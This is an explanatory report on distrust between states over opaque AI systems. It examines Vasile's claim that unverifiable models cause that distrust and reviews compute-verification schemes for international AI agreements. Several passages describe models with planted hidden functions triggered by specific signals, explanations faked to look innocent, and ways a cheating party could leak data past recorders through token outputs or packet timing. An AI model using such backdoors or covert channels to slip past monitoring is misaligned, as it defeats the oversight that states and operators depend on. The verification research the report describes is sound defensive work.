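# The "Digital Trust Deficit" Between States and the Opacity of AI Systems

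## What the phrase means and where it comes from

The "digital trust deficit" is distrust between states over each other's artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Those who use the phrase say this distrust arises because nobody can fully follow how a modern machine-learning model reaches its outputs, so a government can't verify a foreign model before coming to depend on it. Other writers agree that states distrust each other over AI but blame older causes, especially rivalry and secrecy. The cause affects where governments should direct their effort, because research that makes models easier to understand should bring states together if the problem is opacity, but mostly won't if it is rivalry.

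Submarine hunting provides a real example. At the end of 2023, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) reported that American maritime patrol aircraft had used British AI algorithms to process their data for the first time. The work is part of AUKUS, a security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All three countries fly the same aircraft, the Boeing P-8, which drops sonobuoys (floating listening devices) into the sea. The AI sorts what the buoys pick up so that the crew can find a submarine sooner.

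The British software that the American officer has to approve might never flag one class of submarine. That could be accidental, because the British had few recordings of that class, or deliberate. The two would look the same from inside the aircraft, because the screen would stay empty either way. The officer can test the software on American recordings, but those cover only submarines the Americans have already heard. He can also ask for the British recordings. But sonobuoy data is highly sensitive even within the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group to which all three countries belong, because it reveals what each country can detect, where its buoys are and what it is tracking, according to Breaking Defense's *P-8 trilateral algorithm to hit field this year* (2024).

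The Americans used the software anyway. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* records that the three countries also developed algorithms together, and that an Australian P-8 flew with those algorithms in July 2025. But few groups of governments are this close.

### From "trust deficit disorder" to "digital trust deficit"

The wording goes back to the *Address to the General Assembly* (2018), in which António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, said that the world had a bad case of "Trust Deficit Disorder". He meant trust in national institutions, among states and in the international order. Technology was one cause among many, as malicious acts in cyberspace, such as disinformation campaigns, were diminishing trust among states. He also spoke about AI as a threat to jobs and as a weapon, but he did not suggest that states distrust each other because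 they can't understand each other's algorithms.

Guterres had set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation that July, with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, as chairs. In June 2019 the panel's report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, applied his phrase to states and digital technology. The panel wrote that trust among nations had weakened as states came to care more about strategic competition than about common interests. It said digital technology made this worse by giving states new ways to spy, manipulate public opinion and get into critical infrastructure. It added that governments had a reason to keep AI research secret, since a breakthrough could shift the balance of power.

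Every item on that list is something governments do. The panel did ask for AI systems whose decisions people can explain, but in its discussion of human rights, for the sake of the people those decisions affect. It also thought that trust could come after cooperation, citing the Cold War, when rivals worked together on a few shared interests, such as non-proliferation, and a little trust followed.

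"Digital trust" on its own usually meant something quite different from trust between governments. Chakravorti and Chaturvedi (2018), in *This is how digital trust varies across the world*, compared 42 countries in a project of the Fletcher School at Tufts University and Mastercard. They treated users of online services as the ones who give trust, and companies and regulators as the ones who guarantee it. Among other things, they measured how much "friction" (slow pages, extra security codes) users would put up with before abandoning a transaction. They found a "trust deficit" in digitally mature countries, where people had the best services and the least patience, and a surplus in fast-growing digital economies such as China's. The exact phrase "digital trust deficit" was in print by 2022, again in the business world, when the consultancy KPMG published *Reversing the Digital Trust Deficit*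 by Tuteja, the head of its cyber security practice.

The meaning of "digital trust" has since widened. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) uses the term to cover cybersecurity, data protection, AI governance and digital sovereignty, and counts dependence on foreign technology among the risks to digital trust.

Dumitru-Cătălin Vasile, of Romania's National University of Political Studies and Public Administration, gave the longer phrase its present sense in *Forging Digital Trust Across Borders*, a paper for a management conference in Bucharest in October 2025. Vasile (2025) wrote that a "systemic lack of verifiability" creates "what we term the 'digital trust deficit'", and that it forces states to assume the worst about a partner's AI, for example that a shared logistics system might contain a kill switch or that a medical one might steal genetic data.

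The phrase in this sense is about a year old and comes from one conference paper. Many people describe the same problem in other words. In GZERO Media's *The US–China AI space has "Zero Trust"* (2026), for instance, the political scientist Ian Bremmer says there is "literally zero trust" between the United States and China on AI. Unlike Bremmer's phrase, Vasile's also implies that unverifiable models cause the distrust. A reader can accept that the distrust exists but doubt this explanation.

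### Trust, reliance and verification

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. Trusting somebody also involves expecting them to honour a commitment or take one's interests into account. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference in a 1986 essay, "Trust and Antitrust", with the story that Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him without, in this respect, trusting him. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he had never agreed to be their clock.

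Verification is any process by which one state checks whether another is doing what it agreed to do. Trust, reliance and verification can easily occur separately. A navy with no alternative may rely on a foreign satellite service whose owner it distrusts. Allies may trust each other's intelligence reports without checking them. States send arms inspectors to count another government's missiles because they don't trust that government.

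On these definitions, a state relies on a model but trusts or distrusts the government and the company behind it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who wrote *No One Should Trust AI*, proposes engineering AI for accountability instead. Others do speak of trusting the system itself. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) argues that transparency is necessary for trust, and so for judging an AI trustworthy. But he thinks it is more fruitful to work on the people and institutions around the AI than on the model alone.

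Verification can also stand in for trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a safety pact between the two countries could still work if each is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This makes "trust deficit" a slightly odd name for what Vasile describes, since on his account states mainly lack the means of checking. His remedy is to replace "trust me" with "verify me", and a state that could verify everything would need less trust in its partner.

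### What a trained model is

The AI models at issue are long calculations full of numbers that no person chose. A small network that recognizes handwritten digits, a standard teaching example, shows how this works.

1. A picture of 28 by 28 dots goes in as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each dot.
2. A middle layer has, say, 100 units. Each unit multiplies every one of the 784 numbers by a weight of its own, adds up the results, adds one further number, and passes the total on if it is positive (otherwise it passes on zero). In symbols, unit *j* computes *h*ⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ).
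3. Ten output units, one for each digit, combine those 100 results in the same weighted way. The digit with the highest total is the answer.

The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. Training corrects the weights. A program feeds in a picture with a known label, measures the error *L*, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, replacing *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. After many thousands of rounds, the network recognizes digits well. It has 79,510 weights, counting the added numbers, while large language models have billions.

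An ordinary program contains rules that somebody wrote and a reader can find, such as "if the pressure passes this limit, sound the alarm." The list of weights contains no such rules. A weight of 0.37 between one dot and one unit affects the answer only in combination with the other 79,509 numbers, and its effect changes from picture to picture, so a reader can't tell what it does by looking at it.

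The weights determine the network's answer for any given picture, so anyone who holds them can find that answer by running the model. But nobody can run it on every picture. Even if each of the 784 dots could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, or about 10²³⁶. A government can therefore hold a complete foreign model, with all its weights, and still be surprised by its output. People call such a system a black box because they can observe what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the reasoning in between.

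### Three sources of opacity

The difficulty of reading weights is only one reason an outsider may be unable to see how a system works. Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three such reasons in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. These reasons also apply to states with little change.

In cases of **deliberate secrecy**, the owner could show how the system works but chooses not to, whether to protect a commercial advantage, stop people from gaming the system, or hide something discreditable. Britain's reasons for guarding its sonobuoy recordings would fall into this category.

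**Lack of expertise** can make a system opaque even when its code is open to anyone, because most people lack the specialist skill to read it. Governments differ widely in how much of this skill they have. The World Bank lists dependence on foreign talent, technology and cloud platforms among the weaknesses of developing economies.

Some opacity comes from the nature of the model. Even when the owner has published everything, an expert reader can't follow the reasoning, because a calculation over thousands or billions of weights does not break down into the kind of steps people think in. The digit network is opaque in this way even to the person who built it.

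Better science could remove only the last of these, and perhaps only in part. With money and time, a government can make up for a lack of expertise by training or hiring specialists, but it can't overcome a partner's secrecy that way. A perfect method for reading weights would be useless to a state whose partner won't hand them over, and it might make the partner less willing to do so, since the weights would then reveal more. Even if science made models clear to experts, they could remain opaque to everyone else, and a minister would still have to trust a specialist's account of what a model does. Von Eschenbach notes that the methods available when he wrote did little to make models less opaque to most observers.

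### What a state may want to verify

"Can we verify this model?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

One question is what the model will do. This includes whether the submarine detector will flag every class of submarine in every sea, including the ones nobody tested, and whether it contains a hidden function, behaviour that appears only under conditions its user doesn't know about. The evidence has to come from testing the model or interpreting its weights, so the black box problem applies fully.

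Opacity also covers how the model was built and is run: which data went into it, how much compute (specialised chips and data centres) the training took, who can alter it, and whether the version in the aircraft is the one that passed the tests. These details matter to a buyer because a state that uses foreign AI in its armed forces also inherits the developer's design assumptions, training data and operating limits, as Gupta (2026) points out in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*. Much of the evidence consists of records, hardware and logs, which an inspector can examine without following the model's reasoning.

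The remaining question is what the other government intends. In early June 2026, the United States placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models made by the American company Anthropic, which barred foreign nationals and overseas governments from using them, according to International Business Times UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*. European governments worried that Washington could withdraw access whenever its priorities changed. Studying the models' weights would not have warned them, because the decision was made by the US government. Evidence about a government's intentions comes from its past conduct and from what it would lose by breaking its word.

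A good answer to one question does not guarantee good answers to the others. An honest government can unknowingly supply a faulty model. A model can also work perfectly until the hostile government that supplied it cuts off updates.

Even the term "kill switch" covers more than one of these. Vasile uses it for something hidden inside a shared model, which concerns what the model will do. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) is about American models being shut off from outside, after a brief shutoff that increased Europe's desire for its own AI. Washington's ability to cut off a service depends on whose computers the model runs on and under whose laws, and whether it would do so depends on its intentions.

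There are three competing views of the digital trust deficit. Vasile argues that opaque AI systems cause the distrust, so states would cooperate more if they could see how a partner's model reaches its outputs. On a second view, states can check each other's compliance without understanding the models. On a third, the distrust comes from rivalry and secrecy, and states would distrust each other's AI even if every model were easy to read.

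## The view that opaque AI systems cause the distrust

Vasile's argument has four steps.

1. States cooperate on AI only if they can verify what their partners are doing.
2. Nobody can verify an opaque model.
3. A state that can't verify a partner's model assumes the worst about it.
4. A state that assumes the worst declines to build or share AI with that partner.

The argument applies to honest governments as well as hostile ones. Suppose one government builds a targeting model, doesn't tamper with it, and offers it to an ally. It can't prove that the model is clean, because a tampered one could pass the same tests. Its promises don't help, since a dishonest government would make the same ones. If the ally can manage without the model, it loses little by declining, but it could lose a battle by accepting a tampered one. So it declines, and both governments go without something they wanted.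 Rivalry can't explain this refusal, since neither government meant any harm.

Vasile makes stronger claims than his argument needs. He writes that an opaque algorithm makes verification "impossible" and that a black box is an "unacceptable, unquantifiable risk". The argument would still work if tests left a little doubt, provided the possible loss was large enough for that doubt to deter a government. He also writes that states cooperate when they can verify a partner's intentions as well as its actions, but no inspection of a model could verify both.

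### Three fears

According to Vasile, a state that can't see inside a partner's model has three things to fear. Opacity explains some of these fears much better than others.

The gravest fear is that the partner has planted a hidden function. Vasile imagines a targeting model secretly trained to ignore one class of aircraft, or to fail when it detects a particular electronic-warfare signal. The user would find out in the middle of a war. He also imagines a shared logistics model that sends troop locations, fuel stocks and supply shortages back to the country that built it. Opacity explains the fear about targeting models well, since the trigger would lie somewhere among a huge number of weights. It explains the fear about logistics models less well, because a model only turns inputs into outputs and can't send anything abroad unless somebody gives it a connection, which the host country can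 watch or cut. The host would mainly have to worry about information concealed in outputs it already meant to share.

States also fear losing their data. The European Union's data protection regulation and China's personal information law both restrict the transfer of citizens' data. A model can also memorize parts of its training data and later reproduce them, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2019 in work that Vasile cites. A company that develops a drug-discovery model with a foreign state's laboratory might therefore fear that the model has memorized the company's chemical formulas. Opacity makes this fear worse, because nobody can tell from the model's weights what it has memorized. But the two laws would restrict data transfers even if models were transparent.

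Finally, a model may reflect another country's values. An American content-moderation model that favours free speech would be useless in Germany, which has strict laws against hate speech, and a Chinese social-credit model would conflict with the individual rights central to the EU's AI Act. Opacity has very little to do with either example, and German regulators would probably reject the American model sooner if they could inspect it. Opacity matters more when the values are hard to spot, as in Vasile's passing example of a financial model biased towards the partner's economy.

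### Explainable AI as a go-between

Vasile's remedy is explainable AI (XAI), a family of methods meant to show people why a model gave a particular output. He argues that a partner could use these methods to check a model without seeing all its source code or training data, so the owner could show good faith without giving away its secrets. He calls XAI a neutral mediator, meaning a process both sides can rely on when they don't trust each other.

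One way a partner could check a finished model is with a separate tool that produces a post-hoc explanation, an approximate account of how the trained model reached its output. One common tool, SHAP, gives each input a score for how far it pushed the output up or down. An ally could feed a targeting model 10,000 images of friendly, neutral and hostile forces and look at which pixels each answer depended on. If the model was recognizing tanks by a mark in the corner of the picture, the ally would have reason to question its reliability.

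Alternatively, the partners could ban black boxes from a project and agree on an interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, whose whole logic a person can follow. Vasile takes this idea from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 for using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes.

He also hopes XAI would calm negotiations. If a skin-cancer model trained mostly on Western Europeans failed on darker skin, scientists in a partner country in Africa or South Asia could use XAI to show that the model had learned to associate melanoma with pale pixels. The two teams could then correct the training data instead of arguing about racism.

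Vasile wants an "IAEA for algorithms" to certify states' explanations, because a state could fake them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. He says little about how the new body would work, including what its inspectors could demand to see or what would happen to a state that turned them away.

### Four proposed uses

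Vasile proposes applying the remedy to four kinds of project. He calls these proposals case studies, but he doesn't describe any states that have used XAI in these ways.

For predicting pandemics, Vasile starts from federated learning, in which a coordinator sends a shared model to each country, the country trains it on its own patient records, and only the resulting updates go back. Germany might still worry that an American model would leak patient data through the updates. Vasile would have German scientists alter one patient's record and see how much the update changes. If it barely changes, they could conclude that the model is learning general patterns rather than individual cases. This check is sensible, but it measures how strongly a record affects the training, and scientists can run it without understanding the model's reasoning.

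In a military coalition, an American drone might report to a German commander only that there is a T-72 tank at ten o'clock. Vasile thinks the commander would ignore this report but could act on it if it came with reasons, such as a 99% visual match, a 95% match on heat signature, an 88% match on intercepted signals and no sign of friendly signals. The German AI would receive the same reasons in a form it could process. But the drone's software would produce these reasons, and a saboteur who could corrupt the targeting could presumably corrupt them too.

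For agreements on climate or money laundering, international bodies such as the UN would require every state to report through the same open decision tree. Vasile's sample rule marks emissions as high risk if satellite data show high methane and a check on shipping manifests comes back false. The remedy is most convincing here because a rule that short can't contain a hidden function, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to tamper with the input data.

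He thinks trust is probably lowest when states share intelligence about terrorists. Before handing over real files, country A would run country B's model on thousands of test records in an isolated environment. It would check whether the model flags people for good reasons or because of a keyword that somebody planted. It would also test whether the model memorizes names, since a memorized name could expose an informant.

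### The limits Vasile concedes

Vasile accepts that explainable AI (XAI) is not sufficient for cooperation, and the weaknesses he lists are quite damaging. Simple, transparent models are often less accurate. He imagines partners choosing between a fully transparent model that is right 90% of the time and a black box that is right 99% of the time, in a field where the extra errors could kill people. A 1,000-page printout of SHAP scores is no use to a general. The EU, the United States and China may each ask for a different kind of explanation, so a model that satisfies one may not satisfy the others.

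He worries most that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does. A capable state could build a malicious model that produces innocent-looking explanations, so a partner would need the expertise to check the explanation method as well. His remedy depends heavily on how well explanations withstand this kind of cheating, which is a technical question.

He still holds that explainable AI is necessary for high-stakes cooperation. This claim is easier to doubt, because his own check on patient records works without an explanation of the model.

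### What the argument rests on

*Forging Digital Trust Across Borders* is an eight-page conference paper that reports no measurements. Vasile didn't interview officials or count the projects that governments abandoned because a model was opaque, and the percentages in his examples are illustrations.

He also credits two books to their reviewers. Vasile attributes *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, to Lim and Liu, who reviewed it in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. He credits the idea that AI systems are opinions embedded in code to Doyle, who reviewed *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The idea comes from the book's author, Cathy O'Neil, who called algorithms "an opinion formalized in code", according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *"Weapons of Math Destruction," by Cathy O'Neil* (2016). These mistakes don't affect the logic of the argument, but they are a reason to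 check the paper's factual claims against other sources.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg supports part of the argument in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He pointed out that a commander can ask a human analyst to justify a finding but generally can't ask a neural network. He expected this to make commanders reluctant to trust AI, and the problem to be worse in alliances because some allies trust AI more than others. As evidence, he cited a 2018 survey in which 13% of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey.

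The survey fits Vasile's argument less well than it seems to. Neural networks are equally opaque in Turkey and Japan, so opacity can't explain why trust was three times as common in Turkey. Lin-Greenberg's example of a reluctant commander raises a similar difficulty. The head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command said he wasn't yet willing to rely on AI to analyse drone video, but the reason he gave was that the programs weren't consistently accurate. Lin-Greenberg also thought that allies could overcome the obstacles, as they had with earlier technologies.

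Several governments have expressed concern about the transparency and explainability of "black boxes", according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), in which the Secretary-General summarized member states' views. The summary lists this concern under technological considerations, and lists miscalculation, unintended escalation and a possible arms race separately, under threats to international peace and security.

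In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) write that the black box nature of AI "complicates" judgements about whether a system is trustworthy, which is a much weaker claim than that it makes them impossible. They also recommend that regional organizations develop AI jointly, so they evidently don't think cooperation has to wait until the models are interpretable.

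All this makes it likely that opacity worries governments, but it doesn't establish the argument's most important claim, that opacity makes them refuse to cooperate.

### Do states assume the worst?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether states plan for the worst. Brooks (1997), in *Dueling Realisms*, found this disagreement even among realists, who see world politics as a competition between self-interested states. Neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz assume that states act on the mere possibility of conflict, since war can destroy a state and a friendly government can turn hostile. Other realists, whom Brooks calls postclassical, think that states estimate how likely an attack is and accept some risk if the reward is large enough. He argues that the lack of a world government doesn't compel a rational state to plan for the worst, and that neorealists only assume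 that it does.

If the mere possibility of a hidden function were enough to deter states, Vasile's remedy would fail, because no explanation or certificate could rule that possibility out. The remedy can only work on governments that weigh how likely a hidden function is. But such a government will sometimes accept an opaque model, if it trusts the maker enough or needs the model badly enough.

Arms control has never offered certainty either. Allan Krass concluded in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1985) that the only workable standard was for inspectors to be able to detect militarily significant violations in time for the other side to respond. He thought that seeking certainty through ever more intrusive inspection would eventually be self-defeating.

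### A worked example

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows when opacity would be decisive for a government that weighs probabilities.

A government is deciding whether to connect its air defences to a partner's target-recognition model. Let *p* be the chance that the model contains a hidden function, *L* the loss if it does, and *G* the gain from joining if it doesn't. The government joins if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

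(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

*On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) sets out the same rule, which comes from the sociologist Coleman's 1990 model of trust.

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *L* is 100 and *G* is 5. A government with no useful way to inspect the model has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and an expected gain of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it refuses.

Now suppose it has an inspection method that catches 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be bad, and the inspection would catch 90 of them and miss 10. Of the 900 good models, it would flag 45 and pass 855. So 865 models would pass, 10 of them bad, which means that a clean result cuts *p* from 0.1 to 10/865, or about 0.012. The expected loss falls to about 1.2 and the expected gain rises to about 4.9, so the government joins. This is just what Vasile would predict. (Inspection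 has a diplomatic cost, though. Of the 135 models it flags, 45 are good, so one accusation in three would fall on an honest partner.)

Changing the partner or the stakes changes the result:

| Situation | *p* when deciding | Expected loss | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary partner, loss of 100, no inspection | 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Refuse |
| Wary partner, loss of 100, clean inspection | 0.012 | 1.2 | 4.9 | Join |
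| Close ally, loss of 100, no inspection | 0.01 | 1 | 4.95 | Join |
| Wary partner, loss of 1,000, clean inspection | 0.012 | 11.6 | 4.9 | Refuse |
| Close ally, loss of 1,000, no inspection | 0.01 | 10 | 4.95 | Refuse |
| Close ally, loss of 1,000, clean inspection | 0.001 | 1.1 | 5.0 | Join |

With a loss of 100, the government accepts the close ally's model without inspecting it, even though that model is just as opaque as the wary partner's. The American crews who flew with British sonobuoy software were probably in roughly this position. With a loss of 1,000, the government rejects the wary partner's model even after an inspection finds no problems.

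Opacity therefore determines the outcome only at certain levels of suspicion and stakes. When the loss is 100, this inspection changes the decision if *p* is between about 5% and 32%. Below that range the government joins anyway, and above it the government stays out even after a clean result. When the loss is 1,000, the range falls to about 0.5% to 4.5%. So when the stakes are very high, a moderately good inspection is useful mainly between governments that already trust each other a good deal.

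A better inspection would widen the range. If the method missed only one bad model in 100, the government would accept the wary partner's model even with a loss of 1,000. With a loss of 100, any method that caught more than about 57% of bad models would be enough. The calculation doesn't show whether real methods can do that against a partner who has designed the hidden function to escape them. Inspection may also deter cheating. In James's model, a person is more likely to keep a promise if somebody is checking.

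What a state gains from an agreement matters as much as what it could lose. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligent AI would be so dangerous that states would gain a great deal from a possible agreement to control its development, so even far from perfect verification could be enough. In the example, raising the gain from 5 to 50 would again make joining worthwhile for the government after a clean inspection, even with a loss of 1,000.

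The calculation treats *p* as given, but governments can disagree about it for reasons unrelated to the model. A government that started at 50% would still be at almost 10% after a clean inspection, about as suspicious as the wary government was before its inspection. Krass describes a similar case in the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance, and the Reagan administration rejected those reports on the same evidence.

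The example also considers only one danger, a hidden function. Suppose there is also a 6% chance that the partner will cut off access to the model during a crisis, again at a loss of 100. The expected loss from a cutoff is 6, which exceeds the gain of 5, so the government would refuse the model even if it knew the model had no hidden function.

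## The view that compliance can be checked without understanding the model

Vasile's claim that nobody can verify an opaque model matters only for agreements that depend on what is inside the model. Suppose two states agree that neither will use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train any one model. An inspector can check this by finding out how many AI chips each state has and what those chips have been doing, without interpreting any model's weights.

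Three groups of researchers have made this case at length. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of checks: security features built into chips, recorders on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify many agreements without any speculative advance in technology. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the Baker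 and Kulp paper, so the groups' agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

Baker and colleagues break the job into four parts. The Verifier, meaning the state that is checking, has to confirm that:

- the Prover, the state showing that it complies, really did the computing it declared
- the declared computing obeyed the rules
- the Prover's known data centres did nothing else
- the Prover has no hidden data centres.

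Checking whether the computing obeyed the rules is the only part of verification that can require understanding a model, and many rules can be checked without it. But all four parts have to work. A government that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to expose it, so a system that catches 95% of false declarations but 30% of hidden data centres has roughly a 30% chance of catching that government.

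### Counting chip time

Inspectors can check a limit on training compute much as auditors check accounts. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice when training a large model. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 chips about 29 days, or roughly 694,000 chip-hours.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner can show what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 are less than half of what a forbidden run would need. The Verifier doesn't have to know what happened in those hours, but it has to keep a running total, because three such months would leave enough unexplained hours for a violation.

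The hard part is confirming the 6.9 million, since the owner's records could be false.

### One scheme, step by step

The Oxford team describes a way to do this with recording hardware on a data centre's connections.

1. **Declare the chips.** The Prover lists its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors count them and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start on this immediately. Some checks work from a distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection of data centres as relatively established. It rates as novel a method that times how fast a chip answers servers in known places, which works because no signal travels faster than light.
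2. **Record the traffic.** Both sides inspect and install hardware that records the data passing through the connections. The Prover keeps the full copy.
3. **Commit to the record.** The hardware sends the Verifier a cryptographic commitment to each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file would produce a different string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find another file that gives the same string. So the Verifier learns nothing about the contents, but the Prover can't change them afterwards.
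4. **Choose samples.** Some time later, the Verifier picks strings at random and asks for the files behind them. The Prover has to produce the originals, because a substitute wouldn't match.
5. **Re-run them.** The files go to a mutually verified data centre, which both sides have inspected and which stands on neutral ground. Its computers repeat the declared work, confirm that the results match, and run the Verifier's secret tests for forbidden activity. Only the verdict leaves the building, and the data centre deletes the files.

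The Verifier never sees the Prover's models, and the Prover can't prepare for the tests because it never sees them. The scheme is meant to ease the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a state to attack. To discourage stalling, the Oxford team also suggests that the hardware could lock each newly trained model with two keys, one from each side, so that the Prover couldn't use a model it had paid for until the Verifier was satisfied.

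Random sampling makes the work manageable. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks will hit at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would expose a Prover that misreported 0.1% of its records about 96% of the time, however many records there were. Sampling suits limits on training, because a large run leaves many records, but not a rule that a state could break with one file. If one record in a million were false, the same 3,200 checks would find it about 0.3% of the time.

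### Proof of training

Training a large model takes weeks, so the Verifier can't repeat all of it. Proof of training checks a training run by repeating parts of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a system in 2023. According to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), all three groups include some version of it.

During training, the Prover saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals, such as every 1,000 steps. It also keeps the code, the training data in the order the program used them, and any random numbers the program drew, and it commits to all of these records. Later the Verifier picks an interval, such as steps 41,000 to 42,000. The neutral data centre loads the weights saved at step 41,000 and reruns the training from there using the Prover's records. If the records are accurate, the data centre ends up with the weights that the Prover saved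 at step 42,000, apart from small rounding differences.

The Verifier only has to compare two lists of numbers. For the digit network, it would check 79,510 weights against 79,510 others, and could do so without knowing that the network had anything to do with digits. The arithmetic of each training step is simple and fully specified. Nobody can read the meaning of the resulting weights, but the comparison doesn't depend on it.

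The Verifier can also leave most of the run unchecked. If the Prover had faked 20 of 100 intervals, checking ten at random would catch at least one fake about 90% of the time.

This could also help with the British submarine software. In principle, a neutral data centre could confirm which recordings the software was trained on and count how many were of each class of submarine, without the British having to hand any over.

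In proof of training, the Verifier has to tolerate small mismatches because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the last digits of the result. A cheat may be able to hide something inside that tolerance. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting data and code designed to pass a partial re-run is an unsolved problem. The method also shows only that the declared training produced the declared model, so the Verifier still has to account for the remaining chip time to rule out a second, secret model.

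### What the Oxford team thinks states can verify

The Oxford team rated six examples of agreements, as they stand today and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
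| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" mean that the state providing the knowledge or chips must find the risk of misuse tolerable. The important change is in the row on data centres, which covers rules on how states train and run large models. These ratings are the team's judgements about systems that mostly don't exist yet, so they show that a group of specialists sees a plausible route, but not that it works.

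The team intends its proposals to hold up even if four pessimistic assumptions all turn out to be true. It assumes that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same chips can produce much more capable models. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work in detail.

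Even so, the team expects rules for AI weapons to stay very hard to verify. Inspectors can put cameras round a data centre, but a drone moves about with its model on board, and its owner wants to keep its position secret. Even a harmless sensor reading could reveal that position if it came with an exact time, because a rival could cause a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse and work out the distance from the delay. For some military computing, the team suggests sealed shipping containers that both sides would inspect before the owner moved them to a secret place, though it calls this idea highly speculative.

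This gap is serious because Vasile's worst fear is about targeting models. But the poor rating applies to rules on how a state's weapons behave, whereas allies who build a targeting model together are pooling resources, which the team already considers verifiable.

### Recorders and sensors in 2026

In the scheme with recording hardware, a recorder made by the Verifier might copy the Prover's secrets, and one made by the Prover might let some traffic through unrecorded. A processor that both sides trusted would solve this, but nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

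Cankaya and colleagues designed a recorder in which each side supplies the parts it relies on. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give the other side a copy of what those parts send out, so the Prover can see every string that goes to the Verifier and confirm that nothing else goes with it. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to a number, both reveal them, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result. The device also overwrites spare fields in each packet and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, because a cheat could otherwise hide messages in the fields or the timing.

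One large leak remains because a re-run doesn't reproduce a language model's output perfectly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheat could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, with every chip fully busy and the cheat controlling all the output, and more exact re-runs would shrink the leak. Nobody has built the device yet, and the team's software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They think a few engineers could build a demonstration in some months.

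Measuring a chip's electric current is another way to tell what it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. His detector was built using only examples of permitted work (the chip sitting idle or running a finished model), with no examples of training, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

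This is an impressive result for a method that uses no information about the model, but it comes from one chip and a small model, and Kimpson didn't test the method against an operator who adapts to it. At the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

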